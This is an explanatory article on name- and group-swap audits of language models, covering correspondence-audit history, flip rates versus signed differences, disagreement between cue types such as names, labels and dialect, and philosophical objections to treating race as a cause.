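# Swapping Names, Countries and Groups in Prompts: What Paired Audits of Language Models Can Show

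## What a swap audit is and where it came from

A swap audit compares a language model's answers to prompts that differ only in one name, country, company or group. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in text (the prompt) and produce text in reply. Researchers and companies are trying them out on decisions about people, such as whom to interview or lend to. Auditors want to know whether the replies depend on who the person is, and swapping a name seems the most direct way to find out.

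Suppose a buyer asks a model how much to offer for a used bicycle, using two prompts that are identical except that the seller is Jamal Washington in one and Logan Becker in the other. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025), in *What's in a Name?*, put this question to GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's most capable models, 100 times for each of 40 names. The suggested offer averaged $154 for sellers whose names Americans associate with White people and $74 for sellers whose names they associate with Black people. The Washington and Becker pair appears in Stanford Law School's interview with Nyarko, *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* (2024). Because only the name changes between the prompts, enough repetitions can show that the name caused the gap. People usually also conclude that the model discriminates by race, because the name signals race, but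 the conclusions about race and about discrimination need evidence that the two prompts do not contain.

The gap in the bicycle offers also depended heavily on the rest of the prompt. Most of the initial gap was between men, with average offers of $226 for White men and $86 for Black men, compared with $81 for White women and $61 for Black women. When the researchers added the make and model, the averages rose to $342 for White names and $338 for Black names. When they added a book value of $500, both averages were $394.

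Replacing the name Jamal Washington with Logan Becker in a prompt is an entity swap. The fixed wording around the name is a template, and the name is a cue, which is any wording that signals a group to the model. A dialect or an explicit label such as "a Black woman" can also be a cue.

### Correspondence audits of employers

Social scientists developed the method to study people. In the older form, researchers sent matched pairs of actors to apply for the same jobs or homes. But two actors never match in everything an employer might notice, and because they know the study's purpose, they may overplay their roles. A correspondence audit avoids both problems by using written applications instead of actors. British researchers were using correspondence audits by 1970.

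The best-known example is the experiment by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). Between July 2001 and May 2002, they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. They sent most ads two stronger and two weaker résumés, and randomly gave one of each two a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively Black but which many respondents did not identify as Black. Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points.

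In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, no employer saw the same résumé under two names. The comparison is still fair because random assignment evens out differences between résumés across thousands of applications. But the result is an average over employers and doesn't show how any one of them responded to the names. Bertrand and Mullainathan wrote of "racial differences" for convenience, but noted that the effects strictly concern how racially distinctive a name sounds.

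### The first audits of language models

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, applied the idea to Claude 2.0, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had a language model draft templates for 70 yes-or-no decisions, from job offers and mortgages to parole and organ transplants, each worded so that "yes" favored the person described. Filling the templates with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups gave 9,450 prompts. Claude 2.0 was more likely to answer "yes" for women, non-binary people and people who were not White, and less likely to for older people. When names replaced the explicit labels, the racial effects shrank, and the effect for Black subjects was no longer statistically significant.

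In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used the résumés and interview transcripts of 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They changed names, pronouns and similar details to make eight versions of each file, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. Eight language models then rated the candidates from 1 to 5. Women scored moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates generally scored moderately higher than White ones.

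Salinas and colleagues found the reverse. Across 42 templates covering purchases, salaries, elections, chess and sports, most scenarios disadvantaged Black-sounding and female names, and names associated with Black women did worst. *Investigating Hiring Bias in Large Language Models* (Veldanda et al., 2023) found neither pattern. Models matching résumés to job categories were robust across race and gender, though they reacted to pregnancy and political affiliation. Salinas and colleagues suspect that the study found no race or gender gap because its measure was too coarse to detect a modest one. That may be right, but it cannot explain why other audits found gaps in opposite directions. The studies used different models, tasks, cues and scales, so comparing them cannot show whether the conflicting results came from the format of the question or from something else.

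All of these results describe models that their makers have since replaced, so they are best read as history. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models the same test. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates for real US job postings, and the two candidates in a pair differed only in name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, called back White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black-sounding ones. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Gao, Jiang and Yan attribute the difference to changes in the training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from text. That explanation fits the data, but GPT-3.5 was the only earlier model tested.

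Tests of newer systems tend to find small or undetectable effects. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found that none of their 36 planned comparisons in hiring, lending and medical triage was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found no racial difference that held up across their full set of comparisons, though their first study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in opioid prescriptions.

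### Measuring the difference between paired answers

A model is in some ways a far better subject than an employer, who would notice if the same résumé arrived fifty times under different names. Each request to a model through a programming interface can start afresh. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, used this to collect 402,500 responses from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on ten scientific papers, changing only the invented author's name, field and university. But a model still retains what it learned in training. GPT-4o-mini could identify who had written six of the ten papers, which had circulated earlier as preprints or in the press, and the team had to rework titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

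Sometimes an auditor can also measure the probabilities behind the written answer. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word before producing one, and Tamkin and colleagues recorded the probability of "yes". A fall from 0.95 to 0.80 is a real difference, even though the most likely answer stays the same. They analyzed it in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". On this scale, a rise of 1.0 takes an even chance to 0.73. If a provider hides the probabilities, an auditor can estimate them by running the prompt many times, as *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) explains.

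Statisticians describe such comparisons with potential outcomes, the results that would follow under each version of a treatment. Let Yᵢ(a) stand for the answer to template i with name a, and Yᵢ(b) for the answer with name b, scoring 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The paired difference is

Dᵢ = Yᵢ(b) − Yᵢ(a).

An auditor can observe both outcomes for a model, but only one for a person at a given moment. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) restates this limit for a patient who either receives a treatment or does not. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the probability of "yes" replaces Y.

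Two summaries of the Dᵢ are common. The signed difference is their average, which keeps the direction. The flip rate is the average of their absolute values, which for yes-or-no answers is the share of prompts whose answer changes in either direction. Auditors have to decide in advance which of these is their estimand, the exact quantity they set out to estimate, because the two can lead to opposite conclusions. In an invented audit of 100 pairs, for example, a model decides whether to interview a candidate under name A and under name B.

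| | Name B: yes | Name B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name A: yes | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| Name A: no | 12 | 36 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

The answer changed in 24 of the 100 pairs, so the flip rate is 24%. But each name got 52 interviews, so the signed difference is zero. If all 24 changes had gone against name B, the flip rate would still be 24%, but A would have 64 interviews and B 40, for a signed difference of −24 percentage points.

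Real audits have found both changes that nearly cancel out and changes that mostly favor one group. In Gao and colleagues' data, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b changed its decision in 11.7% of pairs, 1,382 times in favor of the White name and 1,421 times in favor of the Black one. The net gap was 0.16 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. GPT-3.5 changed its decision in only 5.8% of pairs, but its net gap was much larger because 953 of those changes favored White names and 443 favored Black names. Employers have also been inconsistent in both directions. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, 8.4% of job ads favored the White applicants and 3.5% favored the Black applicants, though the résumés differed as well as the names.

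A flip rate alone is therefore weak evidence of bias. Young and Matthews cite gender-swap flip rates of 9.9% to 43.8% in five models doing emergency triage, but these rates don't show whether women or men were treated worse. They also cite a clinical system that changed its action in 8.7% of repeat runs of the same prompt. But a signed difference of zero can hide real effects that cancel out. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) documents models that favored non-White candidates when the job ad used inclusive language and penalized them when it mentioned cultural fit. The average difference across both kinds of ad could be near zero even though race affected the results for each.

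### Four claims of increasing strength

Write-ups of swap audits often switch between the following claims without marking the change, although each claim requires evidence that the previous one does not.

1. *The answers differ on these strings.* This is already a causal claim, since a prompt quite literally causes the output that follows it, but it concerns only the text tested. Repeated runs are enough to establish it. GPT-4's bicycle offers pass without difficulty: the 95% intervals were $71 to $77 and $147 to $161.

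2. *The answers differ more than they do after harmless rewording.* A model might also change its offer if "buy" became "purchase". *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that any attribute can enter a prompt in many different wordings, and that the usual reading of a swap takes for granted that the choice among them has no effect. Auditors can check by measuring a paraphrase baseline, the change that innocuous edits of similar size produce. Using 20 names per racial group, as Salinas and colleagues did, guards against one odd name driving the result, but it does not supply that baseline.

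3. *The group or country signaled by the cue causes the difference.* Salinas and colleagues say outright that their design identifies the effect of names and does not directly identify the effect of race. Their own transcripts show why the distinction matters. When GPT-4 advised on buying a house, some replies stated the assumption that the White seller lived in a neighborhood with higher prices per square foot. Whether a gap that arises this way counts as an effect of race or of presumed location depends on what the auditor meant to hold fixed.

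4. *The difference is unjustified.* Correspondence audits, as Gaebler and colleagues describe them, assume that otherwise identical people from different groups should receive similar decisions. In hiring, that premise has the law largely behind it. In other settings someone has to argue for it, and for some swaps it is plainly false: a question about malaria pills should get a different answer when Ghana replaces Norway. Salinas and colleagues consider a model that gives more cautious investment advice to clients from racial minorities. Some would defend it, because race correlates with wealth and low-risk investments suit people with less money to lose. Their own view is that any such disparity, even a defensible one, should result from a deliberate decision that weighs the benefits against costs such as stigma and paternalism. Equal answers do not settle the question of fairness either.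 Gaebler and colleagues describe a hypothetical screening system that deletes names and pronouns before rating anyone. It would pass a name swap perfectly, and it could still penalize candidates whose group the model inferred from the rest of the file. In their own data, models could often make that inference from redacted applications.

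## What a swapped word changes besides the group it names

An auditor testing how gender affects a loan decision can indicate gender in the prompt in many ways. The prompt can describe the applicant as "a woman", refer to "her" income, or name her Brenda. If these wordings lead to different answers, the measured effect of gender depends on which wording the auditor chose.

Epidemiologists know this problem from treatments that come in several versions. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* uses the example of starting to breastfeed. Some mothers who start continue for three months, others stop sooner, and some also give their babies other food. The effect on a baby's weight at three months depends on which of these the mother does. A treatment has a unique effect only if all its versions would give the same result for the same person, which epidemiologists call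 treatment variation irrelevance. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains that when this condition fails, a person no longer has a single potential outcome under each treatment. *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernán, 2011) extends the potential-outcomes framework to cover such cases.

For a swap audit, let Yᵢ(g, k) stand for the answer to template i when wording k signals group g. Treatment variation irrelevance then requires

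Yᵢ(g, k) = Yᵢ(g, k′)

for any two wordings k and k′ that signal the same group. If the equation fails, an auditor can still average over wordings, but the mix of wordings becomes part of the estimand. Suppose a model approves 70% of loans for "a man" and for "a woman", but 70% for applicants named Scott and 62% for applicants named Brenda. An audit that uses labels and names equally often finds a gap of 4 percentage points. An audit that uses names nine times out of ten finds a gap of 7.2 points. Both are correct for their own mix.

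Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who helped found the modern theory of causation, objects to part of this account. In *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference*, he argues that the rule linking observed to potential outcomes is a theorem and holds even when versions of a treatment have side effects. Prompts fit that view well, because each exact text has its own well-defined answer or distribution of answers. The difficulty starts when an auditor measures the effect of "Brenda" and reports it as the effect of gender.

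That relabeling is risky because swapping in "Brenda" is a compound treatment, an edit that changes the intended attribute along with other features that may affect the answer. The name suggests an age as well as a gender. Other edits change the text itself, for example its length or grammar.

### What a first name tells people

Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked 7,881 Americans, recruited online, what race or ethnicity they associated with a series of first names. Gaddis used New York birth records to choose names that were alike in race but not in class. About 92% of children named DaQuan had Black mothers, as did about the same share of children named Jabari. But only 12.8% of the DaQuans' mothers had any college education, compared with 56.8% of the Jabaris'.

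Respondents recognized Black names more often when less educated mothers favored them. They identified 91.8% of names in the lowest quarter for mothers' education as Black, but only 59.5% of those in the highest quarter. They also identified Black first names as Black more often with a typically Black surname (82.5%) than with a typically White one (66.5%).

Testing names in advance and keeping those that people most reliably read as Black strengthens the racial signal, but these results show that it also favors names that less educated mothers chose. A list chosen this way may therefore signal race more clearly but separate it less well from class.

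People do infer social class from such names. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, collected 151,899 judgments from 11,530 respondents on 1,000 combinations of first and last names. On average, respondents thought people with Black or Hispanic names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with White names. Ratings of individual names varied a good deal within each group, but most Black names ranked below most White names.

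Earlier, Bertrand and Mullainathan had found little evidence that employers inferred class from the names on the résumés they received. Butler and Homola (2017), in *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names*, also defended names as signals of race, and Crabtree and colleagues cite their study as evidence that class signals did not influence its subjects. The findings are compatible because a survey that asks about class makes people think about it, as Crabtree and colleagues caution, whereas an employer reading a résumé can see the applicant's education and may never consider what the name implies.

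Names can also signal characteristics other than class. Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, published ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics. The ratings varied widely even among names that people associated with the same race and gender. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) finds that other fields had already raised such concerns, but language-model researchers have taken them up unevenly.

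The names auditors use to signal race can differ in other ways too. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) drew on three published sources and took the 50 names most strongly associated with each combination of race and gender. One source supplied Mamadou and Ibrahima as Black men's names and Yitzchok and Kacper as White men's names, so comparing them changes apparent religion and immigrant background as well as race. Another source contrasted Bessie, Mamie and Fannie with Alyse and Kayleen, and the two groups sound like women of different generations.

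### Four ways to signal the same group

Tonneau and colleagues went on to test whether different cues for the same group are interchangeable. Their prompts asked whether to see a doctor, what starting salary to request, or whether some treatment was illegal. They chose cases in which the user's race and gender should not affect the right answer, and asked for only a "yes", a "no" or a dollar figure. They then signaled the user's group in four ways:

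- **Name.** A note told the model that the user was called, for example, Tyrone.
- **Explicit label.** The same kind of note described the user as, for example, "a Black male".
- **Dialect.** The question itself was in African American Vernacular English, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. A native speaker checked every translated component. This cue signaled race only.
- **Dialog history.** An earlier conversation between a model and a real American from the group came before the question.

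In all, they sent 14.8 million prompts to two small open models, Llama-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B, and to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. For each prompt, they measured how far a cue shifted the answer from the one given without a cue. They then correlated these shifts across prompts. A correlation near 1 means that two cues raised and lowered the answers in nearly the same pattern.

| Cues compared | Average correlation of shifts |
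|---|---|
| Same race, different name lists | 0.99 |
| Same race, different collections of dialog history | 0.92 |
| Same race, names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Same race, dialog history and other cue types | 0.70 |
| Same race, dialect and other cue types | 0.49 |
| Same race, different cue types overall | 0.66 |
| Black and White, same cue | 0.98 |

The last two rows show the main result, which is that the type of cue mattered more than the group. Black and White users whose race was signaled in the same way got more similar patterns of answers than Black users whose race was signaled in two different ways.

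Race may still have had an effect, because a correlation ignores any constant difference. If a model recommended $5,000 less to every Black user than to the matching White user, the two sets of shifts would still correlate perfectly. The shared format probably also contributes to the similarity, since every name appears in the same kind of note and the note alone may change the answer.

Tonneau and colleagues measured the racial gap directly by dividing the average result for Black users by the average for White users, for each cue in each of the nine combinations of task and model. In eight of the nine, at least two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. The count for gender was also eight of nine. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, the Black–White ratio ranged from 0.959 to 1.024, so depending on the cue, an auditor could report that Black users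 heard "yes" about 4% less often than White users or about 2% more often.

Not all eight cases are as clear as that. The ratios ran from 0.999 to 1.018 for GPT-5.2's salary advice and from 0.950 to 1.000 for Llama's legal advice, so in both cases the cues disagree only about whether there is a small gap or none. A second measure compared each cue's verdict (favors Black users, favors White users, or no difference) with the majority verdict for that task and model. The two disagreed in 23 of 71 comparisons for race, or 32.4%, and in 22.6% for gender. Three of the seven or eight cues behind each racial verdict were lists of names, which behaved almost identically. This gave names extra weight in the majority, which helps explain why they rarely departed from it.

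### Why the cues disagree

Cues differ in how strongly they signal the group to a model. When Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified 99.3% of users with an explicit Black label as Black. For Black names, the rate was 8.6% to 35.6%, depending on the list, and for dialect it was 9.7%. The model rarely identified users as Black from dialog history. People in Gaddis's survey recognized 75% of Black first names without a surname. The names and questions differed, but the gap is a reason not to assume that a model reads a name as people do. A model may also register a signal without reporting it when asked.

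The cues also change how hard the text is to read. Prompts without cues were at a sixth-grade reading level by a standard readability formula. Dialog history raised the level by about five grades, and dialect lowered it by two-thirds of a grade. The type of cue accounted for 45% of the variation in reading level.

Tonneau and colleagues then estimated how well each of these features predicted the answers. Reading level was a significant predictor in all nine combinations of task and model, and the model's guess about race was significant in seven. In GPT-5.2's salary advice, a guess of "Black" was associated with a recommendation $1,239 higher than a guess of "White", while the race the researchers signaled made a difference of $238. Each extra grade of reading level was associated with a recommendation $254 lower.

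This is weaker evidence than the comparison of cues, because the researchers controlled which cue each prompt contained but not which race the model would guess. Models guessed "Black" far more often after an explicit label, so the labels may account for part of the apparent effect of the guess. Adding controls for length, sentence structure, sentiment and politeness shrank one estimate, for Llama's legal advice, from 4.1 percentage points to 0.4.

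OLMo2 never predicted that a user writing in African American Vernacular English was Black, yet dialect produced larger racial gaps in its answers than in the other two models' answers, with ratios from 0.92 to 1.08. Someone auditing with dialect alone would have called this racial bias, but the model may have been responding to the grammar. The harm to Black users who write that way would be the same, but the remedy would differ, because instructing a model to ignore race does not stop it from reacting to verb forms.

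Even when a model associates a name with status, that association may not affect its decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models on Chilean surnames, some of which belong to a recognizable elite. When the prompt required a guess about schooling, seven models gave elite surnames significantly higher odds of a prestigious background than common surnames. The gap reached 62 percentage points in Gemini 3.6 Flash. Because elite surnames are also rarer, the study included rare surnames with no link to the elite for comparison. The elite surnames scored higher than these in all eight models.

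The same surnames made little difference to decisions about university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid. In five models, including Gemini, the effect was small enough to pass an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect falls within a preset margin (here, a tenth of a standard deviation). The other three results were borderline or too imprecise to settle the question. The profiles contained explicit evidence about each candidate, so a surname probably added little. Similarly, the racial gap in GPT-4's bicycle offers almost disappeared once the prompt gave the make and model.

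Anything a name might signal could explain a difference in a model's responses. To find out which signals matter, an auditor has to vary them separately.

### Separating gender words from names

The gender-swap flip rates of 9.9% to 43.8% in emergency triage come from an audit that tried to do this. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) made 9,346 pairs of cases from a Boston hospital's records. Both versions of a case had the same symptoms, vital signs, history and medications. The gender words and the first name changed together, and the new name came from the same racial group. Five models rated each case's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

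Two of the models, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1, more often gave the less urgent rating to the woman. Young and Matthews reran both with only part of the swap. The ratio in the table is the number of changed ratings that were less urgent for the woman divided by the number that were less urgent for the man, so 1.00 means the two were equally common.

| Edit | Gemini: flip rate | Gemini: ratio | DeepSeek: flip rate | DeepSeek: ratio |
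|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender words and name | 11.7% | 1.34 | 12.0% | 2.15 |
| Gender words only | 19.2% | 1.00 | 11.0% | 1.57 |
| Name only, same gender and race | 18.5% | 0.82 | 9.9% | 1.02 |
| Name and gender removed, age kept | 18.0% | 0.95 | 12.9% | 1.25 |

The full swap changed DeepSeek's rating against the woman in about 8.2% of pairs and against the man in about 3.8%, a net difference of 4.4 percentage points against women. Changing only the gender words gave a net difference of about 2.4 points against women, a little over half as much.

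By contrast, we can learn almost nothing about gender from DeepSeek's flip rate. Replacing one Black woman's name with another, such as Keisha with Aaliyah, changed 9.9% of ratings, nearly as many as changing the patient's gender. Young and Matthews also ran a version of the full audit with name, age and gender deleted from both cases in each pair. That should have left two identical texts, yet DeepSeek rated them differently 11.9% of the time, almost the same as its 12.0% flip rate in the main audit. However, changes in the main audit went against women twice as often as against men, while those between the stripped texts split evenly, so noise does not explain the imbalance.

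Gemini's results look stranger. Neither edit alone produced a tilt against women, and Young and Matthews conclude that the bias arises from the interaction of name and gender. They may be right, but they ran Gemini's main audit through one commercial service and the partial swaps through another. The reported number of outputs is too small to include a rerun of the original cases on the second service, so each partial swap seems to compare answers from two different services. That difference could explain why all three partial swaps changed 18% to 19% of ratings when the full swap changed only 11.7%. DeepSeek's results are easier to trust because all its runs used the same service.

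The last row of the table also needs care. Young and Matthews infer that age carries part of the bias because DeepSeek's ratio was 1.25 with age kept and 1.00 in the version that deleted age too. But the 1.25 comes from comparing stripped cases with the originals, and the 1.00 from comparing stripped cases with each other. Two identical texts would give a ratio near 1 whatever role age played.

A complete design would cross the two cues. Let Y(w, n) be the rating with gender word w and a name typical of gender n, each either f or m. Four prompts per case then give the effect of the word, the effect of the name, and their interaction:

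[Y(f, f) − Y(m, f)] − [Y(f, m) − Y(m, m)].

If the interaction is zero, the word has the same effect whichever name accompanies it. EQUITRIAGE has three of the four prompts. Its name-only swaps stay within one gender, so it lacks the prompt that keeps the gender word and switches to a name typical of the other gender. Crossing cues also has a drawback, since some combinations, such as a 59-year-old man called Keisha, are unusual enough to affect the answer for that reason alone.

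### Whether the bundle is what the auditor wants

Some researchers would not try to separate race from the other things a name suggests. A real applicant's name reaches a screening model with all its associations, and their combined effect determines how the applicant is treated. Crabtree and colleagues describe this as one of two reasonable readings of their data. If people discriminate against Black applicants partly because they presume those applicants are poor, that presumption is part of how racial discrimination works, and an audit that holds class constant removes some of what it was meant to measure. Separating race from class also requires assuming that perceived race does not cause perceived class, which looks doubtful.

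The argument is sound for one estimand, the total effect of certain names on a certain system's decisions, which may be exactly what an auditor of a deployed hiring tool wants. But the total effect of a distinctive name is not the effect of race on Black applicants in general. Gaddis found that only 18.9% of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 had a name that Black mothers chose more often than White mothers did. Auditors prefer the most distinctive names, which are even less typical. To estimate what happens to applicants, an audit would need to use names in the proportions in which people have them.

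The total effect is also a poor guide to fixing a gap. If a model suggests a lower salary for Tyrone because it presumes less education, stating his education in the prompt may close the gap. If the gap persists, the presumption was not the whole cause. Crabtree and colleagues tested this on people by telling 1,858 respondents whether the named person had a high school diploma, a degree from a public college or a degree from an Ivy League university. Respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with White names, though the difference was considerably smaller for Ivy League graduates. Researchers can vary race and class together in the same way with a model for very little money.

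An auditor who draws conclusions only about the effect of a set of names can accept that the names also suggest other things, such as class. Some scholars deny that race can be separated from its associations at all, but even if it can, a conclusion about race needs more than one kind of cue. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue and the range across them, because a pooled average hides disagreement. Agreement between cues is informative when they differ in what they suggest besides race. If names, labels and dialect all produce a gap in the same direction, presumed class might explain the gap for names and grammar might explain the gap for dialect, but neither explains all three.

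## Whether group membership can be changed with all else held fixed

Comparing several cues can isolate the effect of race only if two people could differ in race and be otherwise identical. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that they could not. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, puts on white makeup, and a shop won't take his money for a newspaper and a bank hands him $50,000 without collateral. The sketch resembles an audit in that the man stays the same while his apparent race changes. Kohler-Hausmann agrees that it depicts discrimination but denies that it isolates an effect of race.

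### The constructivist objection

The argument has five steps:

1. The effect of race, as audits usually define it, is the difference between what happens to someone and what would have happened to the same person if only their race had been different.
2. This requires a possible change of race that leaves the person otherwise the same.
3. Race is a social status. Skin color and names mark it, but it consists largely of social facts, such as where people live, what schools they attend and what others expect of them.
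4. A change of race that holds those facts fixed is therefore not a change of race. It changes only the marker.
5. So race has no separate effect for an audit to measure, and "discrimination" must mean something else.

Statisticians had already raised the simpler objection that nobody can assign a race to an adult, under the slogan "no causation without manipulation." Kohler-Hausmann considers that a practical obstacle and argues that the second step fails for a deeper reason. She compares it to asking how Hillary Clinton's inauguration in January 2017 would have affected the number of people riding the Washington Metro. For Clinton to be inaugurated, the election and many events before it would have had to go differently. Similarly, a white Eddie Murphy would have had a different life, which could have changed his education, speech and humor.

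The third step is the constructivist view of race, which many scholars accept. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) defend the parallel view of sex by imagining an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. This is irrational and perhaps unkind, but rejecting women is a different kind of wrong because it belongs to a wider pattern in how society treats them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that anyone who sees this difference already thinks of sex as more than a bodily trait.

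For the fourth step, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann dispute modularity, the assumption in causal models that each cause-and-effect link can change without disturbing the others. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, a gap that arose because women applied more often to competitive departments and that disappeared within departments. A causal analyst would treat department choice as an effect of sex, then hold it fixed to find the direct effect of sex on admission. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means as a social status. If men and women chose departments in the same way, that status would be different, and its other effects might be too.

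They draw the same conclusion about religion. Belief in the resurrection is part of what Catholicism is, not a cause or effect of it. An analyst who controls for that belief has not isolated the effect of being Catholic.

The fourth step is weaker for individuals than for whole categories. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a particular Catholic may skip Mass and that a researcher could describe such a person to an employer and record the response. Doing so would not change what Catholicism means. *On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race*, a 2022 conference paper, similarly argues that many constructivist views allow us to suppose coherently that one individual had a different race. In *Race as a Cause* (2026), Woodward, a leading advocate of defining causes through interventions, agrees that claims about race as a cause are often unclear and violate modularity. He would replace them with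 claims about specific social and economic mechanisms, but he still considers causal analysis central to addressing racial inequality.

### The same problem in machine learning

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) apply the objection to algorithms in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*. Under one popular definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. In their example, an algorithm refuses a mortgage to Nora, who is Latina and earns $40,000 a year. To apply the definition, we have to ask whether she would have got the mortgage if she were not Latina.

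Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that the main theories of race make it hard to ask what would happen if only a person's race were changed. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a social status, it may not be possible to change it without changing other parts of the person's life. Treating race as a biological trait would allow the change, but they reject that view as scientifically outdated.

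Kasirzadeh and Smart also argue that people can disagree about which imagined Nora is most like the real one. She might still earn $40,000, for instance, or whatever a different upbringing would have led her to earn. They do not rule out such comparisons altogether, but they want designers to state which theory of race they are using and what justifies keeping everything else about the person fixed.

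### Changing the signal or one element of race

*Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) avoids the need to change anyone's race by studying perceptions of it. The subject of the experiment is the decision-maker, such as a prosecutor, and the treatment is the defendant's race as the prosecutor perceives it. Perception happens at a particular moment, so researchers can hold fixed whatever came before it, including the defendant's criminal record.

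This approach makes the causal question answerable, but it leaves out earlier effects of race, such as anything biased policing added to the defendant's record. It also assumes that it doesn't matter how the prosecutor learned the defendant's race. Tonneau and colleagues' comparison of cues makes that doubtful for language models.

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, suggest separating race into elements and studying those that can change, such as a name, a dialect or a neighborhood. A name can track race closely. In a later lecture, *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, Wasow and Sen (2025) note that about 90% of people with the surname Washington are Black, compared with 0.14% of people named Yoder. They call studying separate elements a "partial solution". It lets researchers test a specific question but doesn't give them a single number for the effect of race.

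Kohler-Hausmann objects that the elements of race may have effects only in combination. An auditor of a language model can partly test this by varying two elements together. Suppose a Black-sounding name lowers a suggested salary by $1,000 for applicants in one neighborhood and by $4,000 for applicants in another. The auditor can report both numbers, but neither is the general effect of the name or the effect of race.

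### Why the choice of what to hold fixed is partly moral

The critics answered the first reply in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024). They imagine a society that believes in witches, where a researcher shows people a woman who mutters and waves a stick, sometimes with warts and a pointed hat and sometimes without. Viewers see a witch casting a spell when she has the warts and hat, and a woman talking to herself when she doesn't. The warts and hat change what viewers take the muttering and the stick to mean.

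A criminal record can work in the same way. The usual estimate of the effect of perceived race on a prosecutor's decision is the average of

Y(b, x) − Y(w, x),

where b and w mean that the prosecutor perceives the defendant as Black or White, and x is the defendant's record. This notation suggests that x is the same in both cases. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann replace it with bx and wx, the record as it belongs to a Black or a White defendant:

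Y(b, bx) − Y(w, wx).

Suppose neither defendant has ever been arrested. A prosecutor who knows that Black people face a higher risk of arrest may find the Black defendant's clean record more surprising, and so learn something different from each record even though the two are identical.

Researchers must therefore decide which similarities entitle people to equal treatment, a choice that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call "an irreducibly normative exercise". They criticize an earlier study in which Gaebler, Goel and others found that prosecutors charged Black and White people at similar rates when their files were similar. Gaebler and his colleagues took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect on charging. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that whether the finding also shows a lack of discrimination depends on how prosecutors should weigh the same record when people faced different risks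 of arrest.

They are right that a causal estimate cannot settle what counts as discrimination, but the estimate still has meaning. They accept that a researcher could measure the effect of merely showing people hats and warts, though they call that "just a different study". An audit of a deployed hiring tool may need only that kind of study.

### A résumé with a different name

Two copies of an invented résumé list the same high school diploma from a large American city and differ only in the name at the top, which is Emily on one and Lakisha on the other. Neither applicant exists, so no one's past has to change. As a comparison of texts, this holds everything else fixed more completely than any pair of actors could.

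The model may still treat the two diplomas differently. Segregation and neglect have left many American cities with large differences in average quality between schools in Black and White neighborhoods. Kohler-Hausmann points out that an employer might therefore take Lakisha's diploma as evidence of a worse education. A researcher could name a well-regarded, mostly White school on both résumés, but that credential wouldn't be neutral either, because it might prompt other assumptions about Lakisha, for example about affirmative action.

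Under the perceived-signal reply, the swap still has a clear meaning because it measures how the name changes the model's response to this résumé, including any change in how the model interprets the diploma. Under the bundle reply, a second experiment could state the quality of the school and measure the gap that remains. The two experiments estimate different causal effects.
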